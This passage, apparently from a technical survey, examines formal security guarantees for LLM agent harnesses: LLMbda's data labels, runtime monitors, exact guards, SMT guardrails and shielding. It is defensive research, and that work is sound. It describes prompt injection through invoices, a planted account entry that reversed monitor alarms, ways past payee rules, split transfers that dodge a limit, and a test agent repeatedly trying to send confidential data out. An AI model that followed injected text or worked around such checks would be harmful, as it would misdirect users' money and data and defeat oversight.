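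Even this predicate relies on the handler to carry out each directive correctly. McCann's theorem holds for every handler, including one that responds to an approved request to store a note by sending money. Excluding such a handler would require a contract that states which effects a handler may perform for each directive.

In the policy language in McCann's paper, each rule compares trust levels or looks up a capability, and a policy can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not". Such a policy could forbid a program to make any payments, but it could not allow a payment of 3 units from a balance of 5 and refuse a payment of 4. The payment account's rule, a ≤ b − 2, would have to go into one of the other checks, such as a pre-hook.

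### The transparency theorem

An operator that refused everything would satisfy any of these safety predicates. McCann therefore also proves that governance does not change what a permitted program computes. The theorem compares the governed and ungoverned versions of a program t. Let w be a function that answers every request to the outside world, and let every check answer "yes". Then

result(interp(G(h), t), w, all checks "yes") ≈ result(interp(h, t), w)

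for every handler h, function w and program t. The symbol ≈ means that the two agree once we ignore silent steps, so either both return the same value or neither ever returns. The reason is simple: if we remove the checks and records from a run in which every check passes, we are left with the run of the ungoverned program.

This property is useful to engineers who want to add governance to a workflow that already works. It covers only permitted runs, because a refused program never finishes.

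The printed theorem also compares only the programs' results, not their effects. Suppose a faulty operator carried out every payment twice and returned the bank's second answer. Since w is a function, it gives the same answer to the same request, so the program would return the same value as before and the equation would hold. The faulty operator would also satisfy gov_safe. McCann's operator runs the handler once per directive, and he correctly explains that it preserves the effects and their order, but the printed equation does not express this.

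A stronger theorem would remove the checks and compare the two trees of outside effects before w answered anything. It would rule out the doubled payment and apply directly to a language model that gives different answers to the same prompt, which a function w cannot represent.

### Labels on data in LLMbda

McCann's checks concern what a program may do, whereas LLMbda tracks where its data came from. An invoice that an agent reads may contain text that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The payment tool may well have permission to pay, so a permission check would miss the problem, which is that the amount came from a stranger's document.

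Garby and colleagues give every value in LLMbda a label. In their simplest examples, the label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When a program combines values, the result's label contains everything in their labels. A tool can require a particular label before it acts, so the payment tool might accept only amounts whose label has no U.

Programs in LLMbda call the model through a conversation, which is a list of the messages sent and received so far. They can add a message, request a response, clear the conversation, or copy it for a side question and then discard the copy. The conversation also has a label, so if a program adds an untrusted invoice, every later response from the model is untrusted.

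The model is a conditional distribution. For a conversation c and a response r, it gives the probability that the model answers c with r. The security theorem requires only that these probabilities are not negative and add up to at most 1 for each conversation, so it holds even if good answers are unlikely.

A response may also be a program, which LLMbda parses into code and runs. The security theorem assumes nothing about the parser. An attacker might find text that the parser turns into unexpected code, but the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If that conversation is untrusted, so is everything the code computes. Garby and colleagues can therefore prove their theorem for every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. They contrast this with an earlier system, FIDES, whose theorem covers one fixed agent loop.

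### Noninterference

The property they prove is a form of noninterference, which says that data with a given label cannot affect results that do not carry it. It compares two runs. Suppose that the account's owner has a standing order for 2 units, which is trusted, and receives an invoice, which is not. A program does the following:

1. Set s to the amount of the standing order.
2. Set v to the amount the model reads in the invoice, using a temporary conversation.
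3. If v is above 3, set w to "large". Otherwise, set w to "small".
4. Return s, v and w.

Run the program once with an invoice for 1 unit and once with an invoice for 4, and suppose that the model reads both correctly. The results are

| Invoice | s (trusted) | v (untrusted) | w (untrusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 1 | "small" |
| 4 units | 2 | 4 | "large" |

Someone who sees only the trusted results sees 2 in both runs and cannot tell which invoice arrived. The label on w is easy to get wrong, because "small" and "large" are constants in the owner's program but the choice between them depended on v. LLMbda therefore also keeps a label for the current point in the program. In step 3 this label includes U, so w gets a U too. If w had stayed trusted, the invoice's sender could have influenced a trusted value.

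The same theorem covers secrets. If we replace the invoice with a secret balance and U with S, it implies that the public results do not depend on the balance.

### Runs that do not finish

The theorem is harder to state exactly for two reasons. A language model gives random answers, so the theorem has to compare the probabilities of results. LLMbda also sometimes stops a program to prevent a leak, and stopping it can itself reveal information.

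Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret balance is above 5. LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to add the message. Marking the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because with a balance of 3 the conversation would stay public, and the missing message would reveal that the balance is not above 5. Stopping the run still leaks some information, because an observer could see that the run stops with a balance of 7 but finishes with a balance of 3. Garby and colleagues accept this limited leak, as is usual in work on information flow, and call their property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

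They define it as follows. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees the result q in each case. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the run does not finish. The two are compatible if there is some ω with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

The theorem says that two inputs that look the same always lead to compatible results. For example:

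| Balance | Result "yes" | Result "no" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The smallest possible ω consists of the larger number from each column of results, 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 0.9, so the two runs are compatible. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 for one balance and 0.1 for the other, and every run finished, ω would have to add up to 1.8, and the theorem would rule the program out.

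If both runs always finish, compatible results must be identical, so nothing leaks. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the results (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average probability of not finishing, so the guarantee is weak for an agent that often fails to finish. In the example, the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2.

The theorem also covers only one run at a time. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks data, retries failed plans in an ordinary loop outside its tracking. Each retry can leak a little information, and the loop can repeat without limit. An LLMbda agent retries inside the language, where the labels still apply, but the theorem would not cover a similar loop added outside the agent.

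To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any part of a computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and puts an empty value in its place. They prove that the second way gives every visible result at least as much probability as ordinary execution does, that it gives the same probabilities for any two inputs that look the same, and that its probabilities add up to at most 1. Its results can therefore serve as ω for both inputs at once. The skipping has to happen during the run, because the model may write some of the code then.

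### Endorsement

Strict labels would block some ordinary requests. If a user asks the agent to pay the amount stated in a file, the payment tool will reject the amount because it is untrusted. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` instruction that removes the untrusted label (U) from a value. Each use of `endorse` appears in the program, so a reviewer can find it.

A program that endorses an amount from an invoice lets the invoice's sender influence a payment, so the theorem no longer guarantees that untrusted data has no influence on trusted results. Garby and colleagues prove that secret data, such as the balance, still cannot affect public results, however the program uses endorse and whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. The one exception is the leak through runs that do not finish.

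### An interpreter that takes the oracle as an input

The definitions so far describe probabilities, but a single run of a program needs actual replies. The LLMbda interpreter is a Lean function that takes the oracle as an input. The oracle receives the call number and the conversation so far, and returns a response. The interpreter is deterministic, so it always does the same thing given the same program and oracle. It also takes a step limit, which Lean programmers call fuel, so that it always terminates.

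The call number is part of the oracle's input, so the oracle can return different answers to the same question. For example, a program might question the earlier model, which proposes 3 units with probability 0.9 and 1 unit with probability 0.1, in two temporary conversations. If the program asks the same question in both and compares the answers, they may differ because the oracle has a separate entry for each call.

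The theorem that Garby and colleagues call oracular correctness connects this interpreter to the probabilities. For the program above, there are two ways to calculate how often the answers differ:

1. Add up the probabilities of the two sequences of replies in which they differ, which gives 0.18, as before.
2. Fill in the oracle's whole table at random beforehand, drawing each entry independently from the model's distribution. Then run the interpreter with this table. The answers differ for 18% of the tables.

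The theorem states that these two methods agree for every program and every final result:

probability of the result in the semantics = probability of drawing an oracle with which the interpreter reaches that result, given enough fuel

The noninterference theorem is about the probabilities, but people run the interpreter. Without the link between the two, the interpreter might contain a mistake that the security proof does not cover. Garby and colleagues believe their language-model harness is the first whose own executable code is the subject of machine-checked security theorems.

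The link assumes that, given the conversation, each reply is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. This assumption would fail if the provider replaced the model partway through a run. In live use, the oracle sends the conversation over the network to a real model. The Lean proofs treat this network code as an unknown function and do not verify it.

### The AgentDojo banking test

A language could have a strong security theorem and still be too restrictive to use. Garby and colleagues therefore wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The 16 user tasks and 9 attacks make 144 pairs. They ran each pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

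Randori handles a task in three stages. First, the model writes a program for the user's request before the agent has read any outside data. The agent then practises running the program in an artificial world and asks the model to repair it until it works. Finally, the agent runs the program with the tools that stand for the user's account and files. The practice stage is needed because an error message from real data would be untrusted, and so would a program repaired in response to it. The benchmark's bank is also a simulation, which Garby and colleagues wrote as functions in LLMbda.

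They compared Randori with CaMeL, both with and without CaMeL's policy checks. The table gives 95% intervals for the tasks completed. Its last column covers only the 47 pairs in which the agent's program could plausibly have done what the attacker wanted.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks resisted (47 harder pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75% ± 18.9 | 65% ± 6.7 | 139 of 141 |
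| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75% ± 20.0 | 63.4% ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorse, Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% ± 7.2 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorse, MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks off, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks off, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 | 138 of 141 |
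| CaMeL, checks on, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30% ± 8.1 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, checks on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 | 141 of 141 |

Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures happened with GPT-5.2 on the same pair of task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had changed the file. The agent's program had endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack, but they also block the same task when the file is unaltered. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would have to judge whether the file's contents were genuine, and the labels carry no information about that.

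The figure of 1,296 runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the agent's program would never have contained the action the attacker needed, so the attack would generally have failed without any labels. That leaves 423 runs that tested the labels, and these repeat the same 47 pairs. Garby and colleagues account for this and give an interval of 92.4% to 100% for a perfect score and 90% to 99.8% for GPT-5.2.

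The Randori paper concludes that Randori completes as many tasks as CaMeL does with its checks off, within the intervals. With no attack, the intervals are so wide that they could hide a large difference in either direction. Under attack, the conclusion looks doubtful for MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL with its checks off completed 12.7 percentage points more tasks than Randori, and if we treat the two estimates as independent, the interval for that difference is about ± 9.7 points, which excludes zero. This comparison is also imperfect, because some of the attacked CaMeL runs never finished and are not counted in its figures. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with its checks on is much clearer, at least under attack, where Randori completed 65% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL completed 30%.

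### What each theorem promises

The two developments protect against different faults in the payment account. McCann's operator prevents the harness from paying without asking for permission, although the printed gov_safe guarantees this only up to the first check. LLMbda's noninterference theorem doesn't require any tool to check anything. If a programmer wrote a payment tool that accepted every amount, the labels would still be correct and the theorem would still hold, so the library's developer has to label the sources properly and put a check in each sensitive tool.

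Suppose the harness does ask for permission, but the amount comes from a stranger's invoice. McCann's theorem allows the payment if the checks approve it, and his model does not record where the amount came from. In LLMbda, a payment tool that accepts only trusted amounts will refuse this amount unless the program has endorsed it.

Neither theorem implies that the balance stays at zero or above, because a payment that overdraws the account can have every permission and a trusted amount. That guarantee still needs the rule a ≤ b − 2.

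Neither theorem implies that the model's answer is correct. If the owner enters a genuine invoice for 3 units as trusted data and the model returns 4 as the amount, that amount is still trusted and the payment is permitted. The owner then pays 1 unit too much, even though both theorems hold.

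## What runtime verification can decide

The payment account's rule, a ≤ b − 2, can be checked for each payment on its own. Many rules for agents also depend on earlier events, such as a rule that every payment needs its own approval from the owner. A monitor for such a rule receives the events of a run one at a time and has to give verdicts before the run is over, so it can decide some rules but not others.

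### From a rule to a monitor

Suppose that the harness logs three kinds of event: the model reads an invoice (`read`), the owner approves a payment (`approve`), and the harness pays (`pay`). The log omits everything else, including the model's wording. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ □(pay → ○(¬pay W approve))

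¬ means "not", □ means "at every event" and ○ means "from the next event on". p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The formula means that the harness makes no payment before the first approval, and after each payment it makes no other until a new approval arrives.

A monitor gives one of three verdicts on the trace so far. As *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines them, the verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. For the approval rule, a machine with three states is enough:

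| Current state | After `read` | After `approve` | After `pay` | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval in hand (start) | No change | Approval in hand | Violated | Not yet known |
| Approval in hand | No change | No change | No approval in hand | Not yet known |
| Violated | No change | No change | No change | Violated |

The last state has no exit, because no later event can undo a violation.

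Software can compile such a machine from the formula. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives the usual chain of automata, which works as follows:

1. Translate the rule into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads endless traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often. Do the same for the rule's negation.
2. In each automaton, remove every state from which it can no longer accept any endless trace. A finite trace now leads to a remaining state exactly when some continuation satisfies the rule, or its negation.
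3. Make both automata deterministic by keeping track of all the states each could be in.
4. Run the two side by side. If the rule's automaton has no state left, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton has none left, it is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "not yet known".

In the worst case, the Büchi automaton is exponentially larger than the formula and the monitor is doubly exponentially larger, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). However, the compiler builds both before the run, so the monitor takes only one step per event.

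Another method, formula progression, rewrites the rule after each event into whatever remains to be satisfied. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove in Isabelle that it gives the right verdict on every finite trace, provided the software detects when the remaining formula has become always true or always false. That test can take a lot of computation, and a test that takes less may leave the verdict at "not yet known" for too long.

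Combining separate verdicts on the parts of a rule can miss a definite verdict on the whole. One example is the rule "the owner eventually approves, or an event other than an approval eventually occurs". Before the first event, neither half has a definite verdict, but the whole rule is certain to hold.

### Rules that no monitor can settle

The table follows three rules through one short run, in which the harness pays twice on a single approval.

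| Event | Every payment has its own approval | An approval comes before the first payment | The harness eventually pays after every `read` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| `approve` | Not yet known | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| `pay` | Not yet known | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| `read` | Not yet known | Satisfied | Not yet known |
| `pay` | Violated | Satisfied | Not yet known |

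The rule in the middle column resembles McCann's printed gov_safe, since one approval decides it for the rest of the run. A monitor never reaches a verdict on the rule in the last column. Amjad and colleagues show why with a rule of the same form, that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. After any finite trace, an endless series of invoices without a payment would violate the last column's rule, and an endless series of payments would satisfy it, so a monitor for this rule is useless.

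Some rules fall between these cases because a monitor can settle them only if certain events occur. "Either the second event is an approval, or the harness keeps on paying forever" is satisfied if the second event is an approval. If it is anything else, no later event can produce a verdict, so further monitoring is useless. Amjad and colleagues prove that this never happens with safety properties, because from any point in the run some continuation would produce a definite verdict.

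### What a monitor can enforce

The approval monitor reports a violation at the fifth event, after the payment has been made. To prevent the payment, the harness has to pass it to the monitor as a proposal and carry it out only if the machine would not enter the "violated" state. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, such a monitor must get control at every event that matters to the policy, be able to block the event, and be safe from tampering.

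Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised what monitors of this kind can achieve. A monitor that can only stop a run enforces only safety properties. The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose that a monitor stops every run that violates the policy and no run that complies with it.
2. Take any run that violates the policy. The monitor stops it at some point, on the basis of the finite trace up to then.
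3. The monitor would stop every other run that begins with the same trace. Since it never stops a compliant run, all of these runs violate the policy.
4. The violation therefore shows in a finite trace, which is what makes the policy a safety property.

The argument depends on one run being enough to judge compliance. Noninterference, the property that LLMbda guarantees, is defined over pairs of runs, so a monitor of a single run cannot enforce it exactly. LLMbda's labels enforce a stricter condition that a monitor can check on a single run, so they also block some harmless requests.

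A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can stop the event that would violate it. The payment harness can refuse a payment but can only observe the bank's debit, so it has to act before it knows the debit.

A monitor that may also insert or suppress actions can enforce more than safety properties. Suppose a receipt must follow every payment before the program finishes. If a monitor that can only stop the program permits a payment, the program may finish without writing the receipt. If the monitor stops the program instead, it may stop one that would have written the receipt. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the program proposes the receipt and then release both, or it can write the receipt itself.

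Holding an action back works only if the program can continue without its result. A program that waits for the bank's confirmation before it writes the receipt would wait forever.

Insertion can handle a model that proposes 0 in every round, which no refusal rule could fix. The monitor could pay the oldest invoice itself whenever the balance allows. It would then need a list of the invoices due and their amounts, so part of the model's job would move into the verified code.

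### Exact guards

A guard judges a finished output before anyone uses it. Amer and colleagues ask when a guard can be exact, meaning it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their paper is a preliminary technical report dated November 2026, but its theorems follow from classical results and the proofs are short enough to check by hand.

They treat a policy B as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that receives a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict. Let G(u, r) be the output that the model gives to the prompt u when r fixes its random choices. If every text is a possible output, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable. In outline:

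1. If an algorithm decides B, the guard can run that algorithm and block exactly the texts in B.
2. Conversely, suppose that we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text w is in B. We go through all pairs (u, r) in a fixed order until we find one with G(u, r) = w. The search must end, because every text is a possible output.
3. We run the guard on u and w. Since it is exact, it blocks w if and only if w is in B. The search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides B.

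For an undecidable policy, every guard gives infinitely many wrong verdicts. If it gave only finitely many, we could list them in a table, correct them and obtain an exact guard. A guard that blocks every forbidden text therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. These limits also apply when the guard is a language model. A guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on at least one text.

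The theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because some finite table gives the correct verdict on every possible output. It also does not establish how often a guard errs in practice. Some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A table that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden output through and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. Amer and colleagues prove that such a table exists for every policy, although no single algorithm can fill in all such tables for an undecidable policy.

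A guard's low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker is searching for its errors. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard one time in ten, and that each success causes a loss of at least 1,000 units. The expected loss is then at least 0.1 units per use, however rarely the guard errs on other uses.

### Exact monitors

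The corresponding theorem for monitors assumes that every continuation of a bad trace is also bad. A monitor checks each action just before the program performs it and can stop the program at that point. An exact monitor stops the program exactly when the next action would make its trace bad. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of bad traces is decidable. The proof resembles the one for guards, because an exact monitor lets a program complete exactly the permitted traces.

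The two theorems give different answers to what looks like the same problem. Suppose the language model writes a program for the harness to run, and the program must not pay 4 units. As in Rice's theorem, no guard can decide from the program's text, for every program, whether it will pay, because the program might pay only after some other program stops. We can confirm that a program is harmful by running it in isolation until it tries to pay, but no general procedure confirms that a program is safe.

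A trace is bad if it contains a payment of 4 units. A monitor can easily check each payment the program proposes and block those of 4 units, without predicting what the program will do. It prevents every such payment and interrupts no other run. This is a precise version of McCann's case for checking directives instead of programs. Both depend on complete mediation and an exact list of the forbidden actions.

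Stopping a program midway can cause harm that the theorem does not cover. If the program deletes the old list of invoices and then proposes the forbidden payment before writing a new list, stopping it leaves the owner with no list.

### Harm in the delivered text

Suppose the program may send messages, but some are forbidden because of their content. Sending is allowed in itself, so the monitor must check a message's content to decide whether to stop it, which is a guard's task. Amer and colleagues prove that if the set of forbidden messages is undecidable, no monitor is exact for the rule that the program must never deliver one.

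Two of their examples show which policies are affected. One forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic. No algorithm can enforce that policy, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The other forbids messages that would lead the recipient to perform a harmful action, where the recipient is an idealised computer that runs any program it receives exactly, without limits on time or memory. The researchers warn that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion". People can also misjudge a persuasive message, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

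Sometimes a builder can monitor the actions that text leads to instead of judging whether the text is harmful. When the model writes a script to a file, a monitor that sees only the write has to judge the script from its text. If the harness also runs the script under a monitor, it can let the model write anything and block forbidden actions when the script attempts them. This method fails once the text leaves the system, for example in an email to a supplier.

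A ban on exact phrases remains easy to enforce, because a finite machine can search any text for them. A sender can still convey the same message in other words without violating the ban.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well monitors detect attacks on agents. They took runs that other researchers had recorded, turned the tool calls into events, and fed these to an existing monitor, MonPoly. The runs came from the AgentDojo benchmark and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of individually harmless calls ends in a harmful one. They also used R-Judge, a set of agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

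Their five general rules cover actions that destroy data, disable a protection, commit money, send data out or change the settings of a device. Each rule has the form

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫approved(a))

where ⧫ means "at some earlier time". In one STAC chain the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained a confirmation and deleted the entry, and the monitor correctly stayed silent. In another, the agent sent data out with no approval anywhere in the log, and the monitor raised an alarm.

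MonPoly's logic can also refer to particular values, such as the payee of a transfer. A finite machine like the one for the approval rule could not store an unlimited number of payees. The researchers used MonPoly's ability to refer to values in two narrower rules. One allows a transfer only if the payee already appears in the user's account data, and the other allows an email only if the recipient appears in a directory entry the agent has retrieved. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o and count only successful attacks.

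| Rule and runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Five general rules, STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No ordinary runs available |
| Five general rules, R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |
| Any money action, AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Transfer to an unknown payee, AgentDojo banking | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
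| Any sending of data, AgentDojo workspace | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Email to an unknown recipient, AgentDojo workspace | 203 of 518 (39.2%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

The general rules raise too many false alarms to block actions automatically. If 1% of runs were successful attacks, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues accept this and recommend the rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

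The researchers attribute the false alarms to the recordings, not to the logic. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the condition "approved earlier" is never true. Each rule therefore fires on every action of its type, as a list of forbidden keywords would. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask before they change anything, the researchers found an approval before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so nobody can yet say how well the general rules would perform where approvals exist.

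The rules about payees and recipients are better evidence for monitoring a run's history. In banking, the payee rule lowered detection by about 9 percentage points and false alarms by 20 points, although the second figure comes from only 25 ordinary runs. The researchers also pooled 700 ordinary banking runs from many models and found that the narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none. They report this as highly significant, but the narrower rule fires only where the general one does, so it could not have added any.

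A rule about history is only as reliable as the recorded history. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the material the agent reads, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker. This reversed 94% of the correct alarms in banking and 99% in the workspace tasks. They then changed the rules to accept a name only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made itself. After that, the same attack reversed none, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The fix covers the attack they tested, but an attacker might still become a known payee by actually sending the user one unit of money, because the payee rule counts past senders as known.

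Errors can also enter when software turns tool calls into events. An early version treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore an approval. Because "slack" contains "ack", 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in their runs. The researchers disclose this error and a related one they found after fixing the keywords. Correcting both raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

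Four monitoring programs, including one proved correct in Isabelle, flagged the same number of STAC attacks. This is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but a poor keyword list causes the same false alarms whether or not the monitor is verified.

In about 29% of the STAC cases and most unsafe runs in R-Judge, the harm lies in the content of a text or in how the agent treats it. A monitor of tool calls can catch these cases only by flagging the act of sending, which is the limit that Amer and colleagues describe.

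Replaying old runs also can't show whether an agent that a monitor blocked would find another route, give up, or ask the user. A false alarm wouldn't necessarily ruin the user's task, because the agent might complete it some other way. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, so there would have been time to intervene, but only a live test can show whether intervening would have worked.

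### A solver as the check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, place a check before each action and prove a theorem about it. They assume the language model is an adversary that knows every rule, plans many steps ahead and may output anything, but cannot act without going through the check or alter it. Their theorem must therefore hold for every possible series of proposals, as it would if an oracle replaced the model.

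The model must state each proposed action in a fixed format. Ordinary code combines the action, the current state and the safety rules into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. The system carries out the action if the solver finds such values and refuses it if the solver shows there are none.

In their main example the state consists of the total sent so far (o), a daily limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege level (p). At the start o = 0, ℓ = 500 and p = 1. Two rules must always hold:

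o ≤ ℓ and (ℓ ≠ 500 → p ≥ 10)

An agent that wants to send 600 units might split the sum into three transfers of 200. The system permits the first two and refuses the third, because it would bring o to 600. The agent might then try to raise the limit to 1,000, but only an agent with a privilege level of at least 10 may change it.

The proof is by induction, as for the payment account. The starting state is safe, a refused action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted action leads to a state that satisfies the rules. The last step assumes that the real action does exactly what the formula describes. Wu and colleagues state this assumption, along with the assumption that nobody can alter the rules or the solver.

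Wu and colleagues use an ordinary test for contradiction to refuse actions, although they describe a refusal as a "logical paradox" and appeal to Gödel and Turing. The test can permit an unsafe action when the outcome also depends on the environment's choices. Suppose the payment account holds 5 units and the model proposes to pay 4. If the formula allows the bank's debit to be anything between 0 and 2, the solver can choose 0, find no contradiction and permit the payment. The bank may then take 2 and overdraw the account. Safety requires the payment to be acceptable for every possible debit, not just one. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because every action in their model has exactly one outcome. For the payment account, the solver should search for a debit that would overdraw it, and the payment should go ahead only if the solver finds none.

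In tests with five language models, the solver made no mistakes on a small set of transfer tasks that included both attacks. A language model acting as judge was right in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A separate check of each action was right in 50% of cases for four of the five models. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The researchers call these tests illustrations, which is fair, since the solver's rules exclude both attacks by definition. A running total and one comparison would also have stopped the split transfer.

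The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds, but the solver's time covers only its own work, while the judge's covers producing a complete written answer.

Another test is closer to how people might use such a system. An agent was told to send confidential data from an internal network to the internet. One rule marked the session once the agent had read the data, and another barred marked sessions from the public network. The agent read the data in the sixth round, tried to reach the public network until the twelfth, then stopped. No component had to judge whether any message was harmful. But this was a single run, and it depended on someone having thought of the rules beforehand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules omit a dangerous action, the solver will allow it.

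### Language models as aids to monitoring

People can forget rules or write them wrongly, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* argues for letting a language model help. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own. People in industry mostly write requirements in ordinary language, and translating these into temporal logic is slow and error-prone. The paper cites work by Cohen and Peled in which a language model produced monitors from English descriptions through repeated prompting and checking.

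A mistake at this stage can be hard to notice. "Payments need approval" could mean that one approval comes before the first payment or that every payment has its own. A model might output the weaker formula, and the compiler would produce a correct monitor for it. But the formula is short and does not change during the run, so the owner can test it on a few traces before relying on it. For example, a run with one approval followed by two payments satisfies only the weaker formula.

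The paper also suggests that a language model could make predictions during the run. An ordinary monitor considers every possible continuation, including very unlikely ones, so it often reaches its verdict late. A model trained on driving records might predict that a car will brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing, and the monitor could then estimate the danger earlier.

A monitor that uses a learned model's predictions contains an opaque component of the kind it was meant to supervise. How serious this is depends on what a prediction can change. If the payment harness keeps its rule and can also refuse payments based on the model's predictions, the safety proof still holds, because every payment must still satisfy a ≤ b − 2. A wrong prediction can only delay or prevent payments. If a prediction can also permit a payment that the rule would block, the model belongs to the trusted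 base.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* suggests that a language model might recognise when certain events will not happen again, so that the monitor could stop considering them and reach a verdict sooner. But if the model wrongly reported that a bank had made its last debit from an account, the monitor could declare the account safe while a debit was still possible. The paper says the system can discard unreliable predictions and return to ordinary monitoring, so that correctness "is never compromised". That works only if the system can identify unreliable predictions without relying on the model, and nothing about a confident wrong prediction shows that it is wrong until the event occurs.

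The paper says that systems must still use formal methods to build monitors and enforce their verdicts. It also notes that a call to a language model may take too long for driving or surgery. Both are reasons to use the model before the run, when there is time to check what it has written.

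## How shielding corrects unsafe choices

The payment harness has to reject a payment of 4 units from a balance of 5 while it is still uncertain whether the bank will debit the account. To do so, it needs a model of what the bank may do next. Shielding uses such a model to list the choices that are still safe.

The method comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to enforce a few critical properties on circuits that were too complex to verify or that came from another company without source code. Without changing the circuit, they generated a small component, called a shield, that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. Engineers then need to certify only the shield for those properties. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea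 to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it would fall.

### A game against the environment

Both papers treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The system wins if the play never reaches a forbidden state, whatever the environment does. Given a finite set of states, the system's choices in each and the environment's possible moves, the algorithm is:

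1. Start with all the states that do not already violate the rule.
2. Remove every state in which each choice open to the system leaves the environment some move that leads outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those choices after which every possible move leads back into the set.

If W is the current set, one pass replaces it with

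{ s ∈ W : ∃c. ∀e. next(s, c, e) ∈ W }

where next(s, c, e) is the state that follows s when the system chooses c and the environment then makes the move e. The procedure must end, because each pass except the last removes at least one of finitely many states. Game theorists call the result the winning region; "safe set" is plainer. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way, as one from which the controller has a strategy that works against every strategy of the environment.

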